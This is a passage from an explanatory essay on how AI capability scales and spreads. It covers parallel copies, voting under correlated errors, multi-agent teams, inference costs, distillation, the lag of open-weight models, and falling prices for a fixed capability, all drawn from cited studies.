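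Twice as many copies can do twice as much work in a call centre, where each copy talks to a different customer. Research is harder to divide among copies. In a study of automated AI development, Forethought points out that a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel. Adding AI researchers doesn't add experiments if the chips are already busy, and the AI researchers also need chips to run on.

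Anthropic's 30,000 agents provide a rough check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine internal data and interview staff, concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a big effect, but far smaller than one might expect from 30,000 additional human researchers. METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It is unclear how much of the doubling came from the number of agents and how much from better models or more chips.

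### Many attempts at one problem

If a computer can check the answers, a weak model can perform like a strong one by making many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 250 independent attempts. This takes 250 times as much inference as a single attempt, which may still be a small expense for a proof or a working program.

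But more copies help only with problems the model has at least a small chance of solving, and a model that averages 1 per cent across a whole test may have no chance on most of them. Suppose it solves one problem in ten with a probability of 10 per cent and can never solve the others. The average is still 1 per cent, but 250 attempts on each problem will solve only a tenth of the problems, and a million attempts will solve no more.

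An imperfect checker does damage that is harder to notice. If it accepts one in every hundred wrong answers, and only one attempt in a hundred is right, about half the answers it accepts are wrong, however many copies the user runs. This is why repeated attempts work well in mathematics with formal proofs but poorly for, say, legal advice.

### Votes and averages when errors are shared

Without a checker, a user can still let copies vote or average their estimates. If 25 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time. The assumption of independent errors is a problem for copies of one model.

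Take n estimates whose errors each have a variance of σ², and let any two errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, then divides by n²:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, leaving ρσ². An unlimited number of estimates therefore reduces the typical error by 55 per cent if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 11 per cent if it is 0.8.

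Language models from different companies appear to be close to the second case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found pairwise error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. At that level, averaging all three models would reduce the typical error by only about 8 per cent. The paper also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research, and correlations depend partly on the questions, since an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people is therefore uncertain.

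Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On a second set, with 349 models and more options, two wrong models chose the same option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect errors in the answer keys, since two models that both chose the right answer would be marked as sharing a mistake if the key was wrong. Some may also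 come from attractive wrong options, which would fool people too.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. These shared errors only partly explain why the vote did worse than the best model, because weaker models also lowered its score.

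Copies of a model have the same parameters, so their answers differ only because they pick tokens with some randomness or receive different instructions. A vote among them finds the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions, a model gives the right answer three times in five. On the other 40 per cent, it gives the right answer three times in ten and one particular wrong answer half the time. A single copy scores 48 per cent. A vote among hundreds of copies gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so the score levels off at 60 per cent.

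Asking another model to check the answers doesn't fully solve the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A program that runs the code, or a formal proof checker, doesn't tend to share the model's mistakes.

### Teams of agents against a single agent

Agents can also divide the work instead of all attempting the same problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which differed in whether a leader directed the members and whether they talked to one another. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps. The average success rates on four of the benchmarks, in per cent, were about:

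| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Research on the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

A single agent working on a merger had to search news and company filings one after another, while a team could search them at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every member could already see, and only the third member did anything useful. The results fit Bostrom's expectation well.

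Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that teams without central checking "amplify" errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold for teams with a leader. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Their more useful result is a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. If the rule holds, teams will be less useful as models improve. But as Yang and Shi point out, the effect behind the rule is not statistically significant under a stricter correction, and the main check of the rule used only 20 tasks per comparison.

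Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer. Their team had one agent that talked to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. It scored an average of 28 percentage points lower in the main analysis, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without a limit on how much text it could write, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

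However, the team had a serious design fault. The lead agent planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the other agent carried out about three quarters of the requested changes differently from how the lead agent had written them. A better-designed team might have lost by less, or won. The experiment is good evidence that adding agents to a working system can easily make it worse, but weak evidence about how the best possible team would perform.

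Larger teams also cost more per member. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from one model improved as they grew, then peaked and declined, while the number of tokens rose with the square of the team's size. This would be expected if every member reads every report, since ten members reading ten reports make 100 readings, and twenty members reading twenty make 400.

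A single agent can do some of what teams of agents achieve. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced the members of a team with a library of skills for one agent to use. The single agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse. At least where the single agent came close, the team's benefit had come from dividing the work into roles rather than from having more agents.

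### Ord's argument about inference

Each copy of a reasoning model takes more computing power to run. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in Forethought's essay on inference that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks with it at once. The model is still easy to copy, but a developer can run far fewer copies on the same chips. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* draws the same conclusion.

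By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute is therefore equivalent to about 25 times the training compute. A developer could instead get the same improvement by training a model with five times the parameters on five times the text. That model would use five times as much compute per token, rather than 100 times as much inference compute, so the same chips could run 20 times as many copies.

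Llama costs 24 cents to $4.60 an hour to run, so a job that once took a copy one hour would cost $24 to $460 if it needed 100 times as much inference. An ordinary hourly wage for skilled work is about $24, and an expensive lawyer charges about $460. Ord therefore thinks the first systems to match people at some jobs may cost more than the people. Researchers and governments would then have some time to study such systems before they spread.

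That period may be short if prices fall. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year, and Altman claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold a year. A hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in a little over three years at the slower rate and in two at the faster one. Users can also spend selectively. For example, they might allow 1,000 times the usual inference for a hard mathematics problem and the usual amount for an email. Ord makes this point too, and adds that extra inference helps most with tasks where a computer can verify the answer or that would take people a long time.

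Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but not necessarily the newest ones. In a later essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that the dollar cost of the longest tasks agents can do may be growing faster than the length of those tasks. If the tasks became eight times longer each year and their cost grew tenfold, the cost of doing an hour's worth of human work at the frontier would rise by 25 per cent a year. A company that always needed the best model would then see its costs rise, even as last year's abilities became cheaper.

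## Distillation and falling prices as ways to reproduce a capability

Copying a model exactly requires its parameter file, which the developers of the leading models keep private. Their customers can still collect the models' answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, to give the student some of the teacher's abilities. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. If intelligence were one quantity, a student that matched its teacher on one test would match it on the others.

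### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in a text. A teacher can supply more, because it assigns a probability to every token that might have come next. Distillation uses these probabilities in four steps:

1. Teacher and student read the same text.
2. At each position, both assign a probability to every possible next token.
3. A program calculates how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
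4. Training shifts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the difference and leaves the teacher's alone.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here p is the teacher's probability for token v, and q is the student's. Suppose that after "The sky was" the teacher assigns 60 per cent to "blue", 30 to "grey" and 10 to "dark", while the student assigns 40, 40 and 20. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.75 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or 0.088. A text that continued with "grey" would have given the student no information about how likely the other two words were.

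Outsiders usually have to manage without the probabilities, because commercial services return text and little else. They collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them token by token, as in supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, the student's average loss is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v) = \text{KL} - \sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

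The last term doesn't depend on the student, so both forms of training have the same goal. But a single sampled word carries much less information than the whole list of probabilities, so training on sampled words needs more text.

Either way, the student learns from text it didn't write, which rarely shows how to recover from the mistakes a weaker model makes. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes the answers itself, and training makes each of its tokens more or less likely based on the teacher's probabilities. This requires access to those probabilities, so it suits developers who own the teacher or use an open-weight one.

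### The imitators of 2023

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models. They started from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and used up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

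In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet the imitators scored no higher than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, and some scores fell as the models were trained on more imitation data. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitator wrote an opening paragraph and a tidy list of differences, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

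Imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. A model trained on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on a test of such facts.

People's preferences and benchmark scores tend to agree for models trained in the usual way. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between them across 69 models. But imitation raised the ratings without raising the scores, because a student model can pick up a confident style from far less text than it needs to learn facts. A new model may therefore not fit the pattern seen in existing ones, especially if its developer trained it to resemble a better model.

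The result also depended on weak base models. ChatGPT had learned much more from the web than the imitation models had, and the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of a model's pretraining data. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of the teacher

Distillation looked much better two years later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. Two of the six were already specialised in mathematics, so those two had a better start than the imitators of 2023. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its distilled models outperformed the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning.

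One likely reason is that a weak model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on problems it never solves. A teacher's solution shows the student every step, including steps it would rarely find on its own.

The full cost of distillation includes training the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares distillation with ordinary pretraining on the same compute budget. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation produces the better model up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining does as well. If a developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher too, ordinary pretraining is better.

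Their law predicts the student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's own loss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, under this law, a better teacher helps a student of fixed size and training budget only up to a point, beyond which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. With a larger training budget, a different teacher works best. How much of an ability a student can acquire therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher.

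### Students outside their training domain

Students' gains from distillation vary a good deal, even on the tasks they practise. In *SimOPD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion, in separate runs for mathematics and code. With a standard form of on-policy distillation, the student's average score in mathematics rose from 4.4 to 10.5 per cent, compared with the teacher's 35.0 per cent. In code, it rose from 45.1 to 46.9 per cent, compared with the teacher's 76.1 per cent. The student closed a fifth of the gap in mathematics and about a seventeenth in code.

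Several studies of 2026 trained students on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small specialist model as the teacher of a stronger one. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the scores in per cent were:

| | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student before | 38.9 | 26.3 |
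| Student after | 54.4 | 25.9 |

After training, the student scored about the same as its teacher on both tests, or slightly higher. Before training, it was 13 points behind the teacher in science and equal in following instructions, so a single scale already described the two models poorly. Training added 15.5 points in science and nothing in following instructions. If a single ability had risen that much, both scores should have gone up.

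Other student models have also improved in science after learning only mathematics. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), a distilled model's score on research-level science questions rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent, and the model beat its teacher on a physics test. *SimOPD* reports gains on school science, graduate-level science and a broad exam. In reinforcement learning, too, practice in mathematics fairly often helped with science.

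On-policy training may have helped these students keep their other abilities. Huan and colleagues also distilled a larger model, by fine-tuning students on its mathematical solutions, and those students became much worse at following instructions. *EKLAV* (2026) found a similar weakness in students trained to reproduce a teacher's full reasoning when ranking tables. These students did better than students trained only on the answers in every test from the training domain, but worse in three of four tests from other domains.

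*Interaction Scaling* (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's ability its student retains on unfamiliar tasks. The teacher succeeded on 20 of 44 tasks. The student, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half as many. Counting every task the student solved in either run raises the share to 70 per cent, but gives the student two attempts to the teacher's one. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, the student solved 8 when its reasoning was limited to 1,500 characters and only 3 when the limit was 3,000. The student evidently couldn't sustain the longer reasoning, but it had learned from only 37 examples, so more training might have helped.

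Distillation therefore reproduces performance most reliably on the tasks it covers, and often improves performance on related tasks. None of these experiments shows a student that matched a clearly better teacher on one test and then caught up on all the others without further training. This may be because a smaller student lacks room for everything its teacher knows, but that explanation treats ability as many things to be stored, which is closer to Thomson's sampling model than to a single quantity.

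### How far open models are behind

Open-weight models offer a broader test of how quickly others can reproduce a level of capability, whether by distillation or by their own research. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had been four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones on its index. It had earlier put the gap at three months and 7 points. These figures are approximate. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the closed record would take seven months to rise by 8 points, but it rises in jumps, so an 8-point gap can correspond to a shorter lag.

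The followers also seem to need less computing power. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and about 11 times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. The difference could come from distillation, better training methods or both. These estimates exclude any computing power the companies used for experiments.

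The lag depends on the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber abilities, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

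DeepSeek V4-Pro's results show more clearly why one test is not enough. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. A model with the necessary cyber skills may also stall because it can't plan over many steps. AISI warns that these results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

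AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on writing software exploits. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and distillation may explain the gap. Distillation could have this effect if the teacher model's answers included few exploits, but test scores alone can't establish that it was the cause.

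### What a fixed level of performance costs

AISI also found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Published estimates of how fast the price of a given capability falls range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. They differ mainly in what is priced and how capability is held constant.

Epoch AI picked a score on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, and tracked the price per token needed to reach it. The price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various thresholds, annual price declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch doubted that they would all last.

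A falling price per token can overstate how much the price of an answer has fallen if newer models use more tokens. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new one costs $1 per million and uses 5,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of an answer has only halved, from 1 cent to half a cent.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

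$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} + \beta_2 t$$

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, so Altman's tenfold figure is at the upper end of the range. They attribute the difference between their figure and Epoch's to counting tokens, covering a later period and including more models.

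On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, so capability as a whole has no single rate of price decline. Epoch AI gave a newer estimate of 13-fold a year in September 2026. Zhu explains that this estimate also covers the cost of completing tasks, and that it follows the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

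Zhu asked a different question, which is how prices changed across the market instead of at its cheapest edge. He estimated one ability per model from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, by a method similar to Epoch's index, and compared list prices per token at equal ability. His index changes from month to month by

$$\Delta\,\text{index} = \Delta\,\text{average log price} - \beta \times \Delta\,\text{average ability}$$

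where β is how much the log price rises with each unit of ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. The rise in their ability was worth 0.58 a year, so the index fell by 0.51, or about 40 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 10 to 59 per cent.

| | What the price buys | How the study holds capability constant | Fall per year |
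|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thresholds | A million tokens | A fixed score on one benchmark | Median 50-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completed tasks | The cheapest way to reach a level | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A run of a whole benchmark | An equation that includes the score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A million tokens | One ability from 64 benchmarks | 1.7-fold |

Work that now costs $1,000 would cost 40 cents after two years at Epoch's median rate of price decline, $10 to $40 at the rates of Gundlach and colleagues, and about $360 at Zhu's.

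Averaging over the market explains part of the gap, but in Zhu's data even the prices of the cheapest models above the median ability of January 2025 fell by only 37 per cent a year, and those above the 75th percentile by 57 per cent. Neither threshold was among the highest ability levels, and Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell slowly at low scores.

Zhu's work also shows how much a price index depends on the scale of ability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved differently for models from different years, perhaps because their questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu removed the six, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models did. On one set of estimates, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59 to 32 per cent. With his main method the effect was smaller and could be due to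 chance. This illustrates Michell's objection, since we can tell from a ranking which model is better but not how much a unit of ability costs.

In August 2026 Zhu had also published an index per completed task, which should account for longer answers, but he withdrew it in November. He had measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. The estimates can't show whether the index rose or fell.

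Almost all of the decline in Zhu's index came from new models entering the market. GPT-5 nano, for example, accounts for 43 per cent of the largest monthly fall. Prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 per cent a year. So when a capability becomes cheaper, buyers usually get a different model with a similar score rather than the old model at a lower price. As with a distilled student and its teacher, the new model may not be able to do everything the old one did, and comparing prices at a fixed score doesn't test this.

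### What outsiders still have to pay for

Falling prices make Ord's worry about inference costs more temporary, as Epoch AI argues, but they don't let outsiders produce the next improvement. Distillation trains a student model on its teacher's answers, but it doesn't reveal the teacher's training data, its reinforcement learning environments or the record of failed experiments. Even an open-weight release need not include any of these.

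An outsider also can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean the followers could have got there without a leader. If the leading companies stopped selling access to their newest models, followers would lose both a source of training text and a demonstration of what is possible. They would keep the student models they had already trained, but would have to pay for the next advance themselves.
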